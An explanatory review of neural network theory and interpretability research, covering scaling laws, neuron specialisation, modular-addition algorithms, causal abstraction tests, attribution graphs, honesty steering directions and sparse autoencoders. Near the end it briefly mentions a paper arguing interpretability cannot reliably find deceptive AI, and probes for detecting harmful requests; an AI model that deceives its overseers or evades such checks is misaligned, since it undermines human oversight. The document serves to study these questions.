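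It is a plausible partial explanation, but the formula doesn't imply protection in every case. Atanasov and colleagues show that the error on new data is $(\kappa/\lambda)^2$ times the error on the training data. With 50 directions, 100 examples and a tiny penalty, $\kappa/\lambda$ is 2, so the error on new data is four times the training error. With 99 directions, the ratio is 100 and the factor is 10,000. The danger is greatest when the model has about as many weights as examples, and it falls again as the model grows beyond that.

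Suppose that the variances $\eta_k$ fall off as a power of $k$, as they often do in natural data, and that pattern $k$ accounts for a share of the correct answers proportional to $k^{-(1+b)}$. With little noise and almost no penalty, $P$ examples are enough to learn roughly the $P$ strongest patterns. The error comes from the remaining patterns and is proportional to $P^{-b}$, as long as $b$ isn't too large. If $b$ is 0.1, ten times as much data reduces the error to 79% of its previous value. In this model, the exponent comes directly from the data and the task.

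That holds for whichever resource is scarce. If examples are scarce and the model is already large, enlarging it further brings the error towards a floor, and the remaining gap usually shrinks as $1/N$ regardless of the data. Atanasov and colleagues also found that, in models with random features, random variation between one set of features and another can slow the improvement from more data long before there are as many examples as features. Averaging several models would then help, but an engineer who saw progress slow down might blame the data.

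Using this to make predictions for a language model would require knowing the variances and the shares before training. They are known in advance for a fixed kernel, but a real network changes its features as it learns, which also changes the strengths of the patterns. Atanasov and colleagues remark that nearly all solvable models of scaling are linear in the weights they train. Huang and Deng say the mechanism behind scaling laws in large models is still under investigation, and developers still fit the exponents by training a series of smaller models. Alexander Atanasov told Europa Press that Newton found the law of gravity only after others had identified scaling laws in the orbits of the planets. The comparison is a good one, although the exponents for neural networks vary with the data and even with the formula, unlike Kepler's exponent, which is the same for every planet.

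### When neurons start to specialise

Barbier and colleagues studied networks whose features do change. Their result appeared in *Physical Review X* in July 2026, according to Primorski dnevnik, a Slovene newspaper in Trieste.

Barbier and colleagues use a teacher network with random weights to produce the answers that a student network has to learn. The student has the same architecture but isn't given the teacher's weights. The number of hidden neurons grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, rather than becoming infinitely large compared with everything else. The number of examples is $\alpha d^2$, so it grows in proportion to the number of weights. With 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, for example, the student has 20,000 hidden weights, and $\alpha = 1$ means 40,000 examples. Using a technique from the physics of disordered magnets, they calculate the smallest error that any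 learning method could achieve in this setting.

The result has two phases. With little data, no student neuron resembles any particular teacher neuron, but the student can still learn a rough version of the teacher's function, made of a linear part and a quadratic part. Above a critical value of $\alpha$, student neurons begin to line up with individual teacher neurons, which Barbier and colleagues call specialisation, and the error drops. For tanh networks, whose function has no quadratic part, more data does not reduce the best possible error until specialisation begins.

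Neurons with the largest output weights specialise first because they affect the answers most. When the output weights have two different sizes, the neurons specialise in two separate transitions. In a teacher with two hidden layers, the first layer has to begin to specialise before the second can. Deeper teachers need more data per layer.

These results describe what is possible, but ordinary training often fails to achieve it. From random starting weights, both Adam and a slower sampling method quickly reached the error of the unspecialised phase, or twice that error, and then stalled. When the teacher's output weights took only a few values, the time needed to escape this plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs. When they came from a continuous distribution, the tests were inconclusive.

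Widening the student reduced its error, but only up to a point. With ReLU neurons, a student as wide as the teacher stalled at twice the unspecialised error. One with 500 neurons, five times as many as the teacher, reached about 1.2 times that error. The theory gives the same figure for the average of five separate students, so the extra neurons, which did not learn the teacher's features, seem to work like a committee whose outputs are averaged.

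For these networks, a curve of error against training time would level off at a value that looks final, even though the data are sufficient for a much better solution. It is not known whether large practical models ever get stuck in this way. Real tasks may have structure, deliberately absent from a random teacher, that guides training towards the right features.

Barbier and colleagues also used real images as inputs, shrinking pictures of handwritten digits to 12 × 12 pixels. The predicted error agreed with experiment except when data were scarce. But the answers still came from a random teacher, so the student never learned to recognise digits. The calculation also rests on assumptions that they checked by simulation but did not prove, and for two or more hidden layers it covers only some nonlinear functions. For neurons that square their inputs, their equations seem to give specialisation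 where a rigorous result rules it out. They suspect numerical error, since the solutions with and without specialisation differ by only about 1% in the quantity being compared.

### What the features mean

Even in this model, where features are the main subject, Barbier and colleagues identify a feature by comparing a student neuron with a teacher neuron, and nobody has a teacher for photographs or English text. Researchers can measure how far a neuron's weights have moved from their starting values, but that distance doesn't show what the neuron has learned to detect.

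The other theories have the same gap. A kernel can assign a high similarity to two photographs of lighthouses without containing anything that represents a lighthouse. The signal recursions depend only on averages, which are the same for networks that later learn different tasks. Simon and colleagues want a theory that "sacrifices detail in favor of insight", and that trade-off works well for choosing a learning rate. An engineer could make the place-recognition network of Zhou and colleagues ten times wider and use the maximal update parametrisation so that it still learns features at the same pace. But the engineer would still have to look at photographs to find out that one of its units responds to beds.

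## Describing a network by its algorithm: modular addition

To find out what a trained network does with its features, researchers try to identify the procedure it follows. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, doubt that this procedure is an important gap in our understanding. They argue that experts already understand these networks, because we designed and built them, know what they are for, and know which function we ask them to approximate. They add that experts also understand databases and pendulums, even though nobody can fully predict how those behave. In their view, talk of black boxes mostly helps to sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

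Their list covers the top and bottom of Marr's three levels, the task and the machinery, but leaves out the algorithm in between. The blog post *do we understand how neural networks* complains about this gap. We know the problem and that gradient descent found some solution, but the solution is so complicated that the writer can't say what it is. Either claim is hard to judge for a chatbot, but much easier to judge for a network that does only one kind of sum.

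### Adding modulo 113

Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest.

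The network stores a learned vector of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each possible input. Four attention heads mix the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ into one vector, in proportions that depend on the inputs. This vector goes to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and a final set of weights turns their activations into a score for each of the 113 candidate answers. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

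The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but it still did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes. Alethea Power and colleagues described such delayed jumps in 2022 and named them grokking. We can't tell from the task and the wiring what changed inside the network during those thousands of passes.

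### Numbers as angles

On an ordinary clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because turning the hand adds modulo 12. The trained network does something similar with several clocks of 113 positions each. On a clock of frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. If $k$ is 14, adding 1 to a number moves the hand 14 positions.

The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each input's angle. The attention heads and neurons then combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

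$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

This step has to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do that, because it multiplies the embeddings by proportions that themselves depend on the inputs. The final weights then compare the sum with every candidate answer $c$, using the identity

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

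and add up the results for all the clocks:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}$$

For 100 + 50 and the candidate 37, $a+b-c$ is 113, so the hand has made whole turns on every clock and each cosine is 1. With $k = 1$, the candidate 38 scores 0.9985, almost as high as the right answer. Using a different frequency only changes which wrong answer comes close. With $k = 14$, the candidate 38 falls to 0.71, but 45 now scores 0.9985, since eight steps of 14 positions make 112, one short of a full turn.

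Several frequencies together solve the problem, because a wrong answer that is close on one clock is usually far away on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores for 100 + 50 include these:

| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
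| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, which tie, so the smallest gap between the right answer and a wrong one grows from 0.0015 to 2.4. The network's final loss was about 0.00000024, so it was almost certain of the right answer. To be that certain with one frequency, it would have to multiply its scores by about 10,000, but with these five it only has to multiply them by about 7, which much smaller weights can do.

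### Removing everything except the waves

The formula fits the network well. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores over all inputs and candidates. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of waves of a single frequency mostly explain the activations. Each of these neurons is active for a wide range of sums, so none of them stands for one particular sum, such as 37.

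Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation to test whether the network relies on the waves, which a good fit alone doesn't show. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting all the others at once lowered the loss by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

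Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with values from the fitted formulas raised the loss by 3% and didn't change accuracy. Four more networks with different starting weights used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. In all four, removing the key frequencies made performance worse than chance, and removing the other frequencies improved it.

These improvements are good evidence that the network uses the waves to compute its answers, but they also show that the formula is an idealisation. The network adds small irregularities that the formula leaves out, so predicting its tiny remaining errors would require a more detailed description.

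### Why the jump came late

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for it earlier in training. They used two measures. For the first, they kept only the five key frequencies in the scores and computed the loss. For the second, they removed those frequencies and computed the loss on the training pairs, which shows how well the network could still perform using memorized answers.

Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but the loss with only the key frequencies began to fall and the loss without them rose. The network was gradually moving from memorised answers to the wave-based method, even for pairs it already answered correctly. The memorised answers still interfered with the new method on pairs it had not seen. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised part faded and the test loss dropped.

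Weight decay seems to drive this. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours solutions with smaller weights, and a single rule for all pairs needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of pairs separately. The delayed jump did not occur without weight decay or a similar constraint. There was also no delay when at least 60% of the pairs were used for training, because memorising that many pairs requires large weights. The plateau therefore differs from those of linear networks with small starting weights, where the training loss itself stalls.

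*Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Varma and colleagues with a more precise version of this account, in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete. They used it to predict two behaviours, which they then observed. A network that has generalised can go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples, and some networks make a delayed jump to only middling accuracy. Confirmed predictions are better support than an explanation fitted to one existing curve. Nanda and colleagues concede that their measures can't predict when the jump will come and depend on knowing the finished algorithm.

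This network is a fair test of the claim that design and function are enough. Anyone can list its 12,769 correct answers and read all of its weights, but researchers needed the algorithm to see which ten directions the network depends on, and that it is improving while its test loss stays flat. Guest and colleagues are right that "understanding" has no fixed technical meaning, and someone who only wants to know what the network is for doesn't need the algorithm. But nobody knew how this network computed its answers until a few researchers worked it out, with a good deal of manual work.

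### A second algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They found the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, which they called the Clock, in a standard transformer. They then trained a transformer with constant attention, which always mixes the two embeddings equally and so can't use attention to multiply. It also learned to add perfectly, and its embeddings also formed circles, but it used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

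An ordinary clock face shows how it works. The sums 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all come to 4 o'clock. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8, so all three midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so a network can average the positions of the two numbers and find which line the result is closest to. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the disc.

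The method fails for numbers that face each other. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 6, although these pairs have different sums. The score for each frequency therefore has an extra factor that measures how far the midpoint is from the centre:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the factor is 0.18 at frequency 1, because the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on that circle. At frequency 14 it is 0.82. A network with several circles can therefore use one where the factor is large to make up for another where it is small.

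ReLU neurons can compute the Pizza algorithm without multiplying anything. Two of them give an absolute value, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. Absolute values are enough because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ stays within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$.

Of the two algorithms, only the Pizza makes the score of the correct answer depend on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 (the difference explains everything) to 1 (it explains nothing). The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. The restricted network's accuracy also fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs.

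They then trained many transformers with attention at intermediate settings between constant and standard. As attention became more flexible, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more flexible attention to switch. Some networks may have used both, with a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

Nanda and colleagues reported variants of their algorithm in every network they trained that used weight decay and generalised. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) likewise describes circular embeddings as a robust regularity across studies of this task. Zhong and colleagues found them less consistently. Of their one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that counted as circular, and among those with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. Their criterion was strict, and they varied the attention setting much more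 than others had. Still, many networks with perfect accuracy arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later work.

### Two algorithms or one?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose we want to find a number from 0 to 90, working modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. If it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number in both lists is 10.

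The number 113 is prime, so it can't be split up like this, but each frequency still sorts the numbers into rough groups. At frequency 14, the numbers 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53 are neighbours on the circle, and a neuron active for one is usually active for the others. Other frequencies group the numbers differently. The abstract algorithm chooses a few frequencies, uses neurons that respond to different stretches of each circle, and picks the answer that best fits all of them.

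The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For frequencies chosen at random, McCracken and colleagues proved a bound that grows with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six frequencies are enough for modulus 113 to give a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% below the top score. Eight are enough for a modulus ten times as large.

They tested this on transformers with both kinds of attention and on plain networks without attention, with one to four layers and many training settings. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. In most settings, they could also replace the first layer's neurons with fitted waves without lowering accuracy. In later layers of transformers, many neurons combined simple waves with waves in $a+b$, so the simplest form of the theory fits those layers less well. When the modulus was 66, which is not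 prime, networks preferred frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups.

The abstract algorithm is consistent with the measurements of Zhong and colleagues because it leaves out how a network computes its waves, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. It covers more networks as a result, but it doesn't predict that a circle will fail for nearly opposite inputs. An engineer would need the more specific description to work out which sums are most at risk if part of a network is damaged. The abstract algorithm is also harder to refute, since any network built from enough waves with suitable timing will fit it. The logarithmic growth is the strongest evidence for it because that was the prediction most likely to turn out false.

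In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) treat all the neurons that share a frequency as one object and compare the shapes these groups form across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm, with equivalent representations. If so, the Clock and the Pizza differ only in degree, but we would still need to explain why the correct answer's score depends so strongly on the difference between the inputs in one network and so little in the other.

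### Why waves at all?

All of these studies start from a trained network. Theorists have come at the same task from the other end and asked what a solution must look like. Andrey Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a complete set of weights by formula, for a network with one hidden layer and no attention, whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. Squaring the total produces their product, and

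$$2\cos x \cos y = \cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y)$$

so the product contains the wave in $a+b$ that the network needs. With suitably chosen phases (the starting points of the waves), the unwanted terms cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons. Gromov's construction proves that waves can solve the task exactly in a very simple network, which no study of a trained transformer could do. It doesn't explain why training would choose them.

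Depen Morwani and colleagues (2024) gave a reason in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, for weights of a given total size. Training with weak weight decay tends towards a large margin. They proved that in a network like Gromov's, the largest margin requires the network to use every frequency and each neuron to use only one. For modulus 113, that means 56 frequencies. If these are weighted equally, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, because its cosines nearly cancel. The gap is about 1 per frequency, compared with 0.48 for the five frequencies in the table and 0.0015 for frequency 1 alone.

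This theorem doesn't account for transformers using only a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer learns every frequency if its inputs are fixed codes, but far fewer if it has trainable embeddings or more layers. They can reliably cause this change but don't know why it happens.

A theorem about the best solution also does not explain how a network reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes training as a lottery inside each neuron. A neuron at first responds weakly to many frequencies, until one comes to dominate. Which one dominates depends on how strong each frequency was in the starting weights and how well its phases were aligned. This could explain why different starting weights lead to different sets of frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues had seen. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that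 earlier theories assume waves are relevant by describing the weights in terms of them from the start. It tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

### Checking an algorithm against a network

Because there are several accounts of the same task, researchers need a way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The test changes intermediate results in both the algorithm and the network, and checks whether the two respond in the same way.

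The counting network illustrates the steps. We first write the algorithm with named variables. Let $A$ be the number of active inputs, let $B$ be 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, and let the output be $A - 2B$. Next, we say where the network stores each variable, here $A$ in $h_1$ and $B$ in $h_2$. We then choose two inputs, a base (1, 0) and a source (1, 1). In the algorithm, we run the base but take $B$ from the source, so $A$ and $B$ are both 1 and the output is $1 - 2 = -1$. In the network, we run the base but copy $h_2$ from the source, and the output is also $-1$.

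−1 would never appear in normal use, so the agreement is informative. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and for each variable, and report how often the two outputs agree. If the outputs always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

The difference network gives the same four answers but fails this test. Its hidden activations are (0, 0) whether both inputs are off or both are on, so no part of the hidden layer can hold $B$. Copying activations from the input (1, 1) therefore has the same effect as copying them from the input (0, 0), but the algorithm requires different outputs.

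For modular addition, a researcher has to choose swaps for which the Clock and the Pizza predict different results. Suppose we run the network on 100 + 50 and copy in all ten wave directions from a run on 3 + 4. Both algorithms predict that the answer will change to 7, so this swap can't distinguish them. A run on 75 + 75 is a more useful source because it has the same sum as 100 + 50 but no difference between its inputs. If we copy the components for just one circle from that run, the Clock predicts no change in the scores, while the Pizza predicts that the circle's contribution will grow, by a factor of more than five for a circle of frequency 1.

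### When the map does the work

The test depends on the second step, in which someone decides where the network represents each variable. This may be a single neuron, a direction or a plane, and the formal definition allows any function of a layer's activations, however complicated.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, without a limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm can be matched to any network under assumptions they consider reasonable. Suppose a layer has a different activation vector for each of the 12,769 pairs. A sufficiently complicated map can identify $a$ and $b$ from the vector and compute the variables of any correct algorithm from them. To carry out a swap, it looks up a vector that leads the rest of the network to the required output. The algorithm passes every test, but only because the map has done the computing.

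They also tried it on language models with random weights, using a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The untrained models couldn't do the task, yet the maps reached 100% agreement with an algorithm for it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the layers lose no information about the input. The difference network violates this assumption by treating (0, 0) and (1, 1) alike, so even an unlimited map can't make it pass as a counting network.

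Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which can pick out variables stored along directions or in planes. The wave account of Nanda and colleagues meets this restriction, because it needs only ten directions, and a linear map is too simple to add modulo 113 by itself. But the restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. A researcher who looked for one direction along which activity rises steadily with the sum would find none in this network, because it stores the sum as an angle in a plane. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. As with sparse autoencoders, a sensible precaution is to repeat the test on an untrained network.

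### Several explanations for one network

Linear maps don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as the one the counting network computes, keeping the networks small enough to list and check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with algorithms and looked for matches, several algorithms could pass the causal test on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

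The counting network has a second explanation. Let $O$ be 1 if at least one input is on, let $B$ be 1 if both are, and let the output be $O - B$. This algorithm computes the output without counting the inputs that are on. The network represents $O$ in the direction $h_1 - h_2$, which is 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the four inputs, and $B$ in $h_2$ as before. Since $(h_1 - h_2) - h_2 = h_1 - 2h_2$, every swap gives the result that the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms therefore pass the causal test perfectly, with linear maps, on the same nine numbers.

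Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it. An engineer repairing the counting network can use either algorithm, because both give the right result for any change to the activations. The choice matters to someone who asks whether the network really counts, but the causal test can't settle this. Experiments can't settle some of the argument about modular addition either. The Clock and the Pizza predict different scores, so experiments can decide between them for a given network, but whether they are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail a person wants the word "algorithm" to cover.

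## Circuits or whole-population patterns in large language models

A causal test can check an algorithm only after someone has proposed one. Researchers could propose one for modular addition, but a large language model answers questions on almost any subject, and nobody can list in advance the procedures it might follow. Some researchers therefore work from the bottom up, finding features and tracing how they combine to produce an answer. Others work from the top down, starting with a concept such as honesty and looking for a direction in the whole activation vector that correlates with it. In *Representation Engineering*, Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches to the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views of the brain, and sided with the Hopfieldian one.

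### From a prompt to a wiring diagram

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) took the bottom-up approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper and tried it on an 18-layer model.

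The first step is to copy part of the model using units that people can label. A language model alternates between blocks of neurons, which process each token separately, and attention layers, which move information between tokens. The team trained a second network to imitate the neuron blocks using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. This network resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the neuron blocks' output instead of rebuilding the activations it receives.

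The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also take the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) from the original model and hold them fixed. The input to each feature is then a plain sum, apart from a constant:

$$z_t = \sum_s a_s w_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, $w_{st}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$, and each product $a_s w_{st}$ is the value of an arrow in the graph. In the counting network, inputs (1, 1) give the arrow from $h_1$ to the output a value of 2 and the arrow from $h_2$ a value of −2. For inputs (1, 0) the values are 1 and 0, so a graph describes one input and may not describe another.

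The researchers then delete the features and arrows that contribute little. They label each remaining feature by reading texts in which it is active, and they group similar features by hand.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have memorised the pairing or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then activated features that promote the output "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped Texas, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

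A graph describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital led to completions that weren't capitals. The model answered "Sacramento" when they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by tracing the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

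Some of the agreement between graph and model was guaranteed, because the experimenters held activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so features before that layer could respond only as the graph predicted. The changed answers are better evidence because the set-up did not guarantee them.

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to find signs of planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before it. Changing these features at the line break affected the last word, but making the same change at other tokens had no effect. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model didn't plan or the dictionary had no feature for the planned word.

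The researchers roughly estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also can't explain why the attention layers moved the information they did, because the attention patterns are copied from the original model. When the hard part of answering a question is finding the right sentence in a long document, that may be most of what needs explaining.

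### A direction for honesty

Zou and colleagues needed no dictionary. To find a direction for honesty, they took a set of statements and presented each one twice, once telling the model to act as an honest person and once as a dishonest one. They recorded the activation vectors $h$ in a given layer and subtracted one from the other, which should largely cancel the content of the statement itself. The direction $v$ along which these differences vary most then stands for honesty:

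$$d_i = h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-}) \qquad \text{reading} = v \cdot h \qquad \text{steering: } h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

A large reading suggests that the model is in its "honest" state, and adding a multiple of $v$ pushes it towards that state. A simpler version of the method uses the average difference as $v$.

The two-neuron layer that stored three features shows why adding a direction to the activations can work even if nobody knows what the neurons do. Korean texts set P and Q to (1, 1), so comparing them with texts that have none of the three features gives the direction (1, 1). Adding it to the activations for a legal citation, (1, 0), gives (2, 1). The next layer then outputs 1 for legal, 0 for baseball and 2 for Korean, so the legal feature is still present and the Korean feature has been added.

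But suppose every Korean text in the comparison was also about baseball. The average difference is then (1, 2), and adding it to a text with none of the features turns on both the baseball and Korean features. The direction contains whatever separates the two sets of prompts, intended or not. A direction meant to represent honesty might partly capture the difference between two kinds of role-play.

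Steering raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 36% to 54%. This variant of steering recomputes the contrast for every question, which requires extra passes through the model. The result shows that the direction affects whether the model answers truthfully, but it doesn't show how the model decides what is true.

### The two strategies on the same tasks

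Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) directly compared methods in *AxBench*, using two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts. For detection, they scored how well each method separated texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The difference in average activations scored 0.94, and sparse autoencoder entries scored 0.70.

To evaluate steering, Wu and colleagues had a language model give each answer separate grades from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. They combined the grades with a harmonic mean, so an answer that is fluent and follows the instruction but never mentions the concept scores zero.

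| Method | Steering score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.89 |
| A direction trained for detection and steering | 0.54 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder entry | 0.17 |

These results are stronger evidence against dictionaries than for representation engineering. The comparison also included Zou and colleagues' procedure, which steered about as poorly as the dictionary entries. Prompting the model worked better than every method that changed its activations.

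The comparison also put the autoencoders at a disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues chose each entry by its automatically generated label, while the other methods learned from labelled examples of the concept. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that an entry that is active when a topic comes up often does not make the model talk about it. Once they discarded entries with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods that learn from labelled examples.

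Google DeepMind's interpretability team had planned to use dictionaries in practice, and tested whether they help detect harmful requests (Lewis Smith and colleagues, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. A probe using a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of request. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap between the dictionary probes and the ordinary one, and the team moved most of its effort to other work.

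Both comparisons concern concepts that someone had already named. A probe for harmful requests needs examples of them, whereas a dictionary can reveal a feature nobody thought to look for. Neither comparison tested attribution graphs, which are used to answer a different question. But the graphs are built from similar dictionaries, so they too suffer when entries miss part of a concept. Arora and colleagues found that plain neurons can match dictionary entries on a grammar task, which adds to the doubt about whether dictionary entries are the best parts to build with.

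### Can anyone explain a complex system part by part?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) took the negative results as a sign of a deeper mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argue that large models are complex systems, like weather or societies, whose behaviour emerges from many weak interactions. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast by tracking molecules and psychologists don't start from single neurons. They also doubt that anyone could compress a model's weights, which can fill a terabyte, into an explanation a person can grasp without losing most of what the model does.

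They also point to the record. One example is a project at Google DeepMind that traced how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, chooses the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The explanation held only partly when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying representations from the top down. (Hendrycks was one of the developers of representation engineering.)

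The argument about compression resembles Lillicrap and Kording's, and it also allows for an account of a single behaviour, such as how a model gets from Dallas to Austin. The analogy with weather doesn't establish that the top-down approach will do better. Meteorologists can rely on temperature and pressure because averages over molecules follow regular laws, but nobody has shown that a direction for honesty follows any. The steering scores suggest that many such directions are crude.

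Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, compare language models to organisms, whose intricate machinery evolved through a simple process. They note that biologists made progress by describing cells before they had a general theory. The comparison is a fair defence of collecting cases, but biologists could agree on what a cell is, while Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature is still vague.

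Other researchers accepted much of the criticism without changing sides. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no interpretability method was likely to give high confidence that a model is safe, but that interpretability could still be one safeguard among several. That December, he and his colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they would no longer treat near-complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They would pick a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on a task with a checkable result. Under this policy, a probe or a well-chosen prompt counts as a success if it solves the problem.

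Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He and his colleagues had trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But they estimate that such models need a hundred to a thousand times as much computing power for the same ability. Developers can therefore make part-by-part explanation easier by designing models for it, but this helps little with models that already exist.

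Whether work is ambitious or pragmatic doesn't determine whether it is bottom-up or top-down. A pragmatist may use a circuit if it solves the problem, and Gao's ambition concerns how complete an explanation should be. Much of the dispute is about which use of a description should come first.

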